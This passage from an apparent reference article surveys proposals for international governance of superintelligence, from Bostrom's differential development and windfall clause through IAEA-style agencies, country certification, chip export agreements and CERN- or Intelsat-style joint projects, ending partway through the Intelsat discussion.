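# Concrete institutional designs for the international governance of superintelligence

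## The early proposals and the guidance critics found missing

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its international governance covers the treaties, institutions and technical checks that states could use to control whether, when and how anyone builds it. Much of the discussion goes back to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that building superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe unless people managed the process very carefully.

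The systems closest to superintelligence are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by using software to repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Running the model after training is called inference. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) estimates training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a four followed by 24 zeros) for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025. Training compute appeals to rule-makers because they can count it, whereas nobody can say in advance exactly what a model will be able to do. But it is a rough proxy for capability,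 since better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same number of FLOP each year.

The argument for international rules is that if superintelligence went wrong, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. Bostrom describes the incentive problem in a passage reprinted in *Differential technological development*, an online compilation of writings on the subject. If a technology brings a small benefit B to the country that develops it and a larger total harm H to everybody, a government that expects someone else to develop it anyway will suffer its share of H whatever it does, but can at least gain B by developing it too. Its rivals reason the same way, so the technology gets developed even though the world as a whole loses by it. This reasoning depends on each government expecting someone else to go ahead, and an international agreement is meant to make that expectation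 false.

National restraint without such an agreement gains some time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are judgments, and so is the size of H. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

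### What Bostrom recommended

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Bostrom argued that funding and other policy instruments can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what setting, and that these matter even if the technology is inevitable. He granted much of the objection that cutting research is futile because someone will eventually build any feasible technology. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless research and development effectively cease, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could supply. He also noticed that scientists raise the futility objection against cuts to their budgets but almost never against increases, though the same logic would apply to both.

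The principle is easiest to apply in biology. Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, proposed promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. For nanotechnology, it advised deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire the means of attack. The principle is harder to apply to AI. The 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, arguing that it could help against other dangers and that its own dangers would have to be faced at some point regardless. Bostrom had therefore once favoured hastening the technology whose dangers are the subject of his 2014 book. The two positions need not conflict, because the safest order of arrival depends on estimates about every technology involved. But a government cannot decide which research to fund from the principle alone.

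Bostrom also recommended collaboration between AI projects, as a remedy for racing. If several teams are close to building superintelligence and the first will gain enormously, each has a reason to skimp on safety. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 28* (2015), notes for an online reading group on the book, describes a model of such a race in which a team's performance depends on its capability, less a penalty for the precautions it takes. Grace pointed out that teams would take fewer precautions than one would want but would not drop them altogether, since a team that won without any might gain nothing of value. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out the Nash equilibrium of a race like this, where no team can do better by changing its own level of precaution while the others keep theirs. More teams, and more enmity between them, can raise the danger,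 especially when willingness to take risks matters more than skill. More information can also raise it, which the three found surprising and which is a reason to doubt that openness alone will calm a race.

Bostrom expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, a freer exchange of safety ideas and a more equal division of the gains. An even bargain is easiest to reach early, while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but few people at that stage think the matter is worth bargaining over. Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015) quotes an interview in which Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bostrom also thought a joint international project might warrant almost complete isolation from the outside world, a level of security that was close to infeasible.

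For the time being, Bostrom proposed a form of collaboration that needed no formal agreement. Under his common good principle, developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. Individuals and firms would adopt the principle voluntarily, and laws and treaties might follow. A firm could apply it through a "windfall clause", a promise to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high ceiling, for example a trillion dollars a year. States could make a similar promise covering any country whose output passed, say, 90% of the world's. Making the promise costs a firm next to nothing, because it will almost certainly never have to pay. Bostrom admitted that the principle was vague and would eventually have to be turned into specific requirements that outsiders could verify. Six years later, O'Keefe and colleagues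 (2020) observed in *The Windfall Clause* that people had still suggested few institutional innovations for turning the social responsibility of AI companies into legal commitments.

The book's last chapter mostly advised researchers and donors, and gave foreign ministries little to discuss. Bostrom wanted more strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could reverse a person's view of whether an intervention helps or harms. The chapter also favoured a capable network of supporters, technical work on safety, and the promotion of best practices among AI researchers.

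### Brundage's review

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) praised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as by far the best work on its subject and agreed that the risks deserved serious research at once. He found its chapters on society and strategy lucid but "fairly abstract", with few concrete suggestions for acting on the concerns raised in earlier chapters.

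Brundage found differential technological development "hard to disagree with", but Bostrom gave readers little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how to do either. Bostrom did consider one candidate, whole brain emulation (reproducing the workings of a particular brain in software), but reached no strong conclusion about it because the uncertainties were too great. Brundage added that scholars of responsible innovation, who study how to steer research while it is under way, had shown how complex it is to intervene in an innovation system in real time. This second problem is the more serious one, because a government that had the right list of technologies would still need to know which interventions would change the pace of each, and by how much.

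Brundage agreed that collaboration was critically important but asked how it would come about. Bostrom had mentioned financial cross-investment, in which AI companies own parts of one another and so have less to lose if a competitor develops superintelligence first. Brundage found no explanation in the book of why companies in a competitive market would agree to this, or of how scientific and engineering cultures could become more conscious of safety. Laboratories may not adopt recommended practices that slow them down.

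Brundage also questioned the common good principle. He thought it worth instilling in AI researchers, but calls to build values into the design and governance of technology were not new, and it was "not obvious" how much progress this one represented. AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence was ever developed.

Together, these complaints describe a lack of specific instructions in early proposals for governing superintelligence. Brundage's four-page review did not supply them, and it attributed the book's limitations mainly to the complexity and range of its topics. Some comments that Brundage had contributed to Grace's reading group a few months earlier show where instructions would have to be more exact. For instance, a highly secretive international project makes sense if AI turns out to be easy to improve,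 but much less sense if progress is slow and incremental. The racing model may also be too simple, since customers might reward careful firms, making safety profitable. And "AI" is too broad a category for planning collaboration, because the need to collaborate depends on what people are building.

One participant in the group was unpersuaded, arguing that policy has little to add where incentives already favour safety, so planners should concentrate on the cases where they do not. That seems right about priorities, but planners still have to find out which cases those are, so Brundage's point about precision stands. Later authors tried to supply the missing guidance. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues examined when and how a government could apply that principle, and in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argued for merging frontier AI efforts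 into a single secure project.

### Criteria for policy

Bostrom returned to the subject with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, both also at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), which they first drafted in 2016, they asked what people who disagree about values could still agree to want from policy if superintelligence were coming. They thanked Brundage, among many others, for comments and discussion.

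They called their method a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches a direction to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each direction is the way that position should shift under the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. For example, a person who thinks states should now give economic equality emphasis X should want them to give it emphasis f_Y(X) in circumstances Y, where f is a fairly simple function. If f adds a fixed amount, egalitarians and their opponents should both care more about equality than before, though they will still disagree about how much. The method is useful only if f follows some such pattern, rather than requiring a separate answer for every ideology.

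The paper lists desiderata, qualities that a good policy should have, under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. One is universal benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share in any gains. Another is conditional stabilization, the ability to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination. Such measures might include intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A third is speed and decisiveness. The world should be able either to impose global arrangements much faster than states normally negotiate and ratify treaties, or to slow AI down until ordinary diplomacy can keep up.

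These criteria are more useful than the common good principle, because each follows from a stated feature of the situation and a government could use it to reject a plan. For example, a scheme that leaves outsiders with the risk and none of the gains fails on universal benefit. The criteria help much less with drafting a plan. Conditional stabilization may require one overwhelmingly strong authority, while continuity, another item on the list, means avoiding needless concentration of wealth and power, and the paper gives no way to weigh one against the other. The closest it comes to instructions is a footnote that advises policymakers to practise on existing coordination problems and advises international forums to consider hypothetical ones.

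Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that developing concrete proposals was "a task for further research". They added that such proposals would probably have to be fitted to particular actors, since what an actor can do depends on its capacities, resources and political constraints.

### Six questions for a usable design

Those later proposals need a more exact test than whether they are too abstract. The six questions below were written for this reference, though most of them build on points made by Brundage or by Bostrom and colleagues.

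1. What does the design restrict or promote, and at what measurable line? This is Brundage's question about which technologies to slow, with the demand for a number added. A limit on training compute, stated in FLOP, gives an official something to apply. A ban on "dangerous AI" does not.

2. Who decides, and who can change the decision? As algorithms improve, any fixed number of FLOP comes to permit more capable models, so somebody must have the power to move the line, and to do so faster than states usually amend treaties.

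3. How do the parties check compliance? Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Some things lend themselves to it better than others: an inspector can count chips, but can hardly measure how careful a laboratory's engineers are.

4. What follows a breach? The response has to arrive within the breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to reach a dangerous capability. A penalty that takes three years to agree is useless against a breakout of one.

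5. Why would the states that matter join? Brundage asked what would bring competing firms to cooperate, and the same difficulty recurs among governments. Each has to believe that it will do better under the agreement than by taking its benefit B and hoping for the best.

6. When does it end? In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. That is a condition for ending the ban, but the statement appoints nobody to judge when the world has met it. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what a prohibition of this kind could look like in practice.

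Bostrom's windfall clause, the most specific of the early ideas, is a fair test case. It answers the first question with a figure of a trillion dollars a year. It partly answers the fifth, since firms give up little by making a promise that will probably never fall due. It barely addresses the others. Bostrom noted that the guarantee was worth only as much as people could trust the commitments behind it, but the 2014 version doesn't specify who would collect the money from a firm that had just become the richest and perhaps the most powerful organisation on earth.

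## International bodies to assess, set standards and certify countries

From 2023 onwards, writing on AI governance turned to the institutions that the early proposals had lacked. The best-known suggestion came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2023, three of its leaders said the world would probably need an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, they proposed that any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers released their models.

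In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever preferred an international agency with inspectors to a ban. They argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea of an agency. The proposal didn't give a figure for the threshold above which inspections would apply, or explain why a government would let the inspectors in.

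### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and works to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. States declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors carry out checks, known as safeguards, to verify that nobody has diverted fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to weapons. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Much of the agency's strength comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share civilian technology. Treaty members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the safeguards.

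Nuclear-style declarations and inspections would work fairly well for AI, as long as training needs enormous facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips to uranium and a training run to enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or bombs. On the projections it uses, a single run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. The run would need the computing power of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. A state would struggle to hide a facility that large. It could instead declare the data center and open it to monitoring, and inspectors could compare the chips they found with those declared. AI chips also have few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment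 controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

The comparison gets much weaker once a model exists. Its weights are a file that a thief can copy easily, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Belfield proposes that an agency watch the training run, before there is any file to steal. This is sensible, but the agency would have to catch every dangerous run, and runs keep getting cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that cost a billion dollars when the agency opened would cost ten million four years later, and the agency would have to watch far more sites.

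Nuclear technology and AI also differ politically. Nuclear technology began in state programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI and would lose money by slowing down. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the prospect of mutual destruction eventually pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards restraint, and that nothing comparable had yet restrained the United States and China. The NPT relies on IAEA inspections of states without nuclear weapons. A body that closely copied this design would not inspect the countries leading the development of superintelligence, which most need inspecting.

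The IAEA also took decades to gain its current powers. In *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, Maas and Villalobos (2023) cite critics who note that the agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the NPT of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. In the meantime, Iraq had built secret nuclear sites, which were discovered after the Gulf War. Belfield and Carnegie both rate the agency's overall record highly, and they may well be right, but the IAEA had forty years to develop and an AI agency might not have that long.

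### Four bodies with four jobs

Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight jobs that need doing internationally, from safety research to the control of chips and other inputs. They then grouped these jobs into four possible institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring together experts and existing research to report on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and which remedies look promising. The precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science without recommending policies. The commission's main weakness is that it would have little science to assess. The IPCC's latest assessment as of 2023 drew on 14,000 papers and a mature discipline, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. Thin research leaves governments more room to push their own positions. The IPCC also takes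 six or seven years over each assessment. A report on AI that took as long would describe obsolete systems, so the scientific panel on AI that the UN has since created will have to work much faster.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would draw on technical expertise and reports from states to produce safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check compliance. The checks could range from states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to audits of national regulators, to inspectors searching for large data centers and visiting them. The more intrusive the checks, the harder it is to get states to agree. The main weakness is that international bodies set standards slowly, while a model that was at the frontier a year ago may already be in wide use.

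A Frontier AI Collaborative would pool money from governments and development programmes, buy or build advanced models, and give poorer countries access to them, along with training and infrastructure. It resembles Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries. In return for membership, a country might accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. But a general-purpose model worth sharing may also be capable of harm if misused, and nobody can recall it once copies have spread. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access to models is what poorer countries mainly lack. Around the time they wrote, about 2.6 billion people had no internet connection.

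An AI Safety Project would give researchers and engineers computing power and access to the leading companies' models so they could study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues modelled it on big scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but confined it to safety, unlike the far more ambitious plans for a jointly run laboratory that builds advanced AI. Its main weakness is that companies have good reason to refuse access, because a researcher who studies a model closely may be able to copy it. One remedy is to give researchers only the access each task requires. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour may only require sending it questions. Studying its internal mechanisms requires the weights, though the weights of an older model might be enough. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they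 are most useful, and Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to limit this.

Only the Governance Organization would determine whether someone had broken a rule, and states would first have to agree on the rule. The other three could make that agreement easier to reach by settling facts, offering rewards or improving the technology.

Maas and Villalobos sort international institutions into seven types by function. Two of the seven have no counterpart among the four bodies.

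| Function | Existing example | Nearest body in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G20 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
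| Stabilization and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The lack of an emergency body matters more than the political gap, since governments already have plenty of forums in which to discuss AI. An emergency body would look for weak points, warn states of accidents and coordinate their response. A 1986 convention commits states to give early notice of nuclear accidents, and the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency. Maas and Villalobos found few equivalents for AI. One proposal would warn governments about a particular dangerous system through a notice modelled on the "red notice" that Interpol uses to alert police forces. Another would create a board that could, among other things, stop people uploading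 highly dangerous models.

Some doubt that an international body could react in time once a dangerous system was already in use. That is a reason to agree in advance on who may order a data center to shut down, because nobody will have time to negotiate this during an emergency. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that crisis response may be one of the easier places to begin cooperating, and offers planetary defence as a model, in which countries share observations of asteroids that might hit the Earth. The comparison is imperfect because a government that reports an AI accident, unlike one that reports an asteroid, admits to a failure and reveals something about what it was building.

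### Certifying countries

The Governance Organization has to give states a reason to join, and it needs a way to check on companies without spreading their secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification to meet both needs. An international body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would certify that a country's own AI regulation meets a common standard. The IAIO would deal with governments, which would regulate the companies.

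The IAIO would begin by setting a minimum standard for national regulation. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would have to license three things:

1. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe the data, hardware and training procedure to the regulator beforehand, and the regulator would check that the run took place on that hardware.
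2. Companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power for training. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had kept the rules in the past.
3. Data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. They would have to account for the chips they bought and turn away unlicensed developers.

The IAIO would have to revise these figures regularly. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the example threshold for a model.

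Next, the IAIO would audit the country to check whether national law included the standard and whether the regulator could make companies obey it. A country that passed would receive a certificate. A small country without enough specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, but the country would keep the power to punish them.

Other countries would penalize an uncertified country by refusing imports of products whose supply chains included its AI, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to it. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. States normally prefer to leave the punishment of a rule-breaker to others, but here a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification. Enforcement would therefore go ahead unless states acted together to prevent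 it. The stronger version is harder to launch, however, and if one or two large markets left, the remaining members might fall back on the weaker version or abandon the scheme.

#### Aviation and money laundering

Aviation already divides the work this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and reports the results. National authorities enforce the standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, makes its own assessment of whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it does not. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain a good deal of that improvement, so the figures are stronger evidence that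 the regime is compatible with safe flying than that it made flying safer.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does a similar job for money laundering. The G7 set it up in 1989 as an informal club, without a treaty. It judges countries against 40 recommendations, examining results as well as laws, and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Private banks then tend to reduce their dealings with blacklisted countries. Compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues admit that it is much harder to establish whether criminals now launder less money. AI certification could have the same problem, because auditors can confirm that a country has adopted and enforces the rules without knowing whether the rules make anyone safer.

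#### A country that fails its audit

Suppose a country has one AI company, which owns a data center of 5,000 H100-equivalents. Parliament has copied the IAIO's standard into law, but the regulator has six employees and no way to check what the chips are being used for. The auditors would find that the law meets the standard but its enforcement does not.

If the imaginary government wanted to comply, it could accept help from foreign experts or hand the monitoring over to the IAIO. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train officials there, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

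If the country refused, it would go without a certificate. Customers in certified countries would have to stop buying the company's services, manufacturers that relied on its models would have to replace them, and chip suppliers would stop deliveries. But the 5,000 chips already in the country would keep working. If each averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100 in training, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ and can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under six days. That is too little time to complete an audit, an appeal and a trade ban. The scheme therefore puts very little pressure on a company that needs only a single training run, although it puts real pressure on one that hopes to sell abroad for years.

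The import ban would also be hard to apply. Airport staff can see which airline has landed, but customs officers cannot tell whether engineers used a banned model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Refusing to export chips looks like the more practical part of the penalty. Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle, since World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions for safety and security, and favour those that follow an international standard. A country might still have to show that its ban worked and that a less restrictive measure would not have.

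#### Secrets, seats and soldiers

Trager and colleagues leave inspecting companies to national regulators, partly to protect secrets. In an IAEA-style system, international inspectors might learn how the best models work and carry that knowledge to rival countries. Under certification, the domestic regulator keeps that knowledge from the international body.

The firewall is incomplete, because whoever sets the standard also needs to know what is happening at the frontier. If one company finds an algorithm ten times as efficient as the old ones, the IAIO should lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP to catch models of the same ability. But the company's government may not want to admit that the algorithm exists. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's procedures for handling national intelligence, such as private briefings for the director general and a few trusted staff. Failing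 that, the IAIO could consider a recommended threshold without hearing the reasons for it. They expect this to help with some standards and not others.

The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries that are currently most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO could do the same for AI. Leading states would then have more reason to join, but countries that carry the risks without building the technology would also need a voice. The great powers broadly agree that few states should have nuclear weapons and that aircraft should be safe, but they agree much less about AI. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership of governments and companies.

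The scheme deliberately covers only civilian AI. Its largest omission is therefore anything a state builds under its own authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues wanted to start where progress seemed possible, and did not want arms control, which is slow, to hold up everything else. Companies were also doing most of the cutting-edge work. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.

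Those are good reasons for regulating companies first, but they get weaker as superintelligence gets closer. The more militarily decisive a model looked, the more reason a government would have to take over the project, which would remove the project from the scheme. Suppose a country with an exemplary regulator moves 50,000 chips into a defence laboratory. Its companies still obey the rules, the auditors have no right to enter the laboratory, and the country keeps its certificate. Trager and colleagues also propose, as an option, that the IAIO track the location and ownership of AI chips. This might reveal the transfer, but not what the laboratory was doing with the chips.

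### One agency or several

Carnegie expects no single institution to govern AI and recommends planning for a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, and clubs of states and cities.

Carnegie gives three reasons why this would suit AI. Explaining the science has little in common with regulating military use, so the jobs need different bodies. Each body can have its own members, so the UN can include every country while a smaller group moves faster on something harder. States can also begin with declarations and voluntary codes instead of waiting years for a treaty. This fits a trend that Maas and Villalobos describe, in which states stretch existing institutions to cover new problems and the United States prefers nonbinding agreements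 to treaties.

This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. Carnegie compares AI to electricity, and nobody would put one agency in charge of everything that runs on electricity. It makes more sense for ICAO to handle AI in aircraft and for the World Health Organization to handle AI in medicine.

The argument for dividing the work among several bodies is weaker for superintelligence, where only a few projects matter and a gap between two bodies' responsibilities could be disastrous. One body might set the threshold, a second count the chips and a third receive the warnings, without any of them having the power to order a developer to stop a training run. States would have to give one body that power, and the result would be close to the single agency that Carnegie considers unrealistic.

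Carnegie itself names two drawbacks of a regime complex. The bodies may duplicate or contradict one another, and dissatisfied states can choose whichever body suits them or set up rivals. The second drawback would especially damage certification. A country that failed the IAIO's audit might get a certificate from a more lenient organization, led perhaps by China or by the BRICS group of large emerging economies. If enough big markets accepted that certificate, failing the IAIO's audit would do the country little harm.

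### Chips as the price of membership

Belfield's plan addresses why a state would join, a question OpenAI's leaders did not address. It pairs an International AI Agency, the counterpart of the IAEA, with a Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the NPT. The agency would set safeguards and check that states follow them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

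The agency would monitor companies and their data centers, whereas the IAIO would mostly monitor regulators. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree, since the IAIO can also monitor companies on request. The agency would develop in five stages. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would evaluate the next generation of models and then pool their methods. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at international AI summits. The agency would check compliance first by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised, then by remote monitoring, and finally by sending inspectors into data centers.

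Inspections come last because states and companies dislike them. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Leaving inspections until last is therefore politically sensible, but it would also delay the strongest evidence.

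The Secure Chips Agreement would build on the export controls that the United States placed on advanced chips in October 2022. It would start with a register of chips, and reports from six companies might be enough to compile it. The second stage would add random audits and records of who was responsible for each chip. In the third, manufacturers would add on-chip mechanisms that report or limit what a chip does. Members would not withhold chips from states outside the agency until the fourth stage.

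Belfield thinks the threat would work because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not avoid it by stockpiling. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could begin with very few members. It would also affect little ordinary trade, since these chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. As with the country that failed its audit, though, the threat affects only future purchases, not chips a state already has.

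Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows only some countries to have the best chips. China is the hardest case. Belfield considers an agency of US allies more likely than one that includes China, given US-Chinese hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips by submitting to checks, which the export controls do not.

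If China stayed out, the agency would have to rely mainly on withholding chips. The record so far is not encouraging. Scher and colleagues estimated that China was six months behind, more than three years after chip controls began. An agency of allies could keep its members from undercutting one another, but they still could not safely stop AI development while China was free to continue.

Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would have a duty to promote the technology as well as to make it safe, and Belfield says explicitly that it would not seek to prevent the development of frontier models. A government that wanted to forbid superintelligence could use the same register, inspectors and threat to withhold chips, but it would have to give the agency a different mandate.

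## A joint international project to build advanced AI

Belfield's agency would inspect AI companies but leave them competing with one another. A joint project would remove that competition by having states pool chips, staff and money to build advanced AI together. If no one else were close behind, the project could pause for several months to fix a safety problem without losing its lead. It would also make better use of scarce experts. Brundage points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each currently help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable models.

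People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for several different institutions. Some want a research center that works alongside private laboratories. Others want a project that starts small and grows until it leads the field. The most radical proposals are for a project whose members would forbid anyone else to build comparable models.

### A research center beside the private laboratories

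Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined the mildest version, a publicly funded safety laboratory with its own data centers, much like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described. The laboratory could use CERN's voting rule, under which each of the 23 member states, large or small, has one vote (about 4% of the total) and a simple majority decides. Each state sends two delegates to CERN's governing council, one representing its government and one its scientists.

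States can accept equal votes in particle physics because the results have little military value. They might also accept them in a center that built no frontier models, because little would be at stake. But such a center would still depend on companies for access to the best models, and Chatham House adds that it might have trouble recruiting researchers who would rather work where those models are. It could grow faster than CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build, because a data center can expand a few racks at a time. The center would not slow the race between companies.

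### A project that grows into the leader

Brundage, who had faulted Bostrom for vagueness in 2015, offered a plan of his own nine years later. By then he thought that the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI was the lack of a detailed proposal that answered natural doubts about feasibility. In his version, a growing coalition of companies and countries would:

1. design and build highly secure chips and data centers;
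2. work together on safety research and agree on how to scale AI up safely;
3. pool computing power, engineers and secret algorithms to build AI well beyond human level;
4. spread the benefits, mainly through remote access and weaker copies of the models.

Security is the first step because otherwise someone could steal the world's best algorithms once the project had collected them. Brundage wants the project's security to reach the highest of five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute, which means withstanding attacks by the most capable states. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached level three in 2024. In the second step, companies would attack one another's models to find faults. The public would help decide how much risk to accept, for instance whether the next advance justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

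Members would commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so nobody would have to take a large risk at once. Some promises could be written to take effect only once enough others had signed. The United States would lead, and its closest intelligence partners and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment would join early. Brundage hopes China would join if the first step went well.

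Brundage's sketch is much more specific about the order of work than anything he had found in Bostrom's book, but it is vague about who would control the project. He suggests wider approval for the riskiest decisions, and perhaps panels of randomly chosen people for some of them, but doesn't propose a voting rule. He doesn't settle the project's legal form or its policy on military uses. He also acknowledges leaving open who could sell its inventions, which a government would want to know before funding the project.

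Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. The United States would make decisions after consulting the other members, and members who disliked a decision could leave. Belfield thinks that any voting system would risk deadlock or a US defeat, and that the United States would accept neither. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies got access to the technology according to how much they paid. Belfield puts the F-35 programme's initial cost at $400 billion, roughly the price of building and operating a data center for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, and notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

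The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, install them in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, it would do the same with the following generation. Belfield ranks this allied project against a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one person's judgment, but the low ranking on feasibility is hard to dispute.

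### Votes in proportion to shares

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes a different precedent. Intelsat was an international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital, earned a return and voted in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

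On fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European votes. For a few of these decisions the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so Europe could delay them but not block them.

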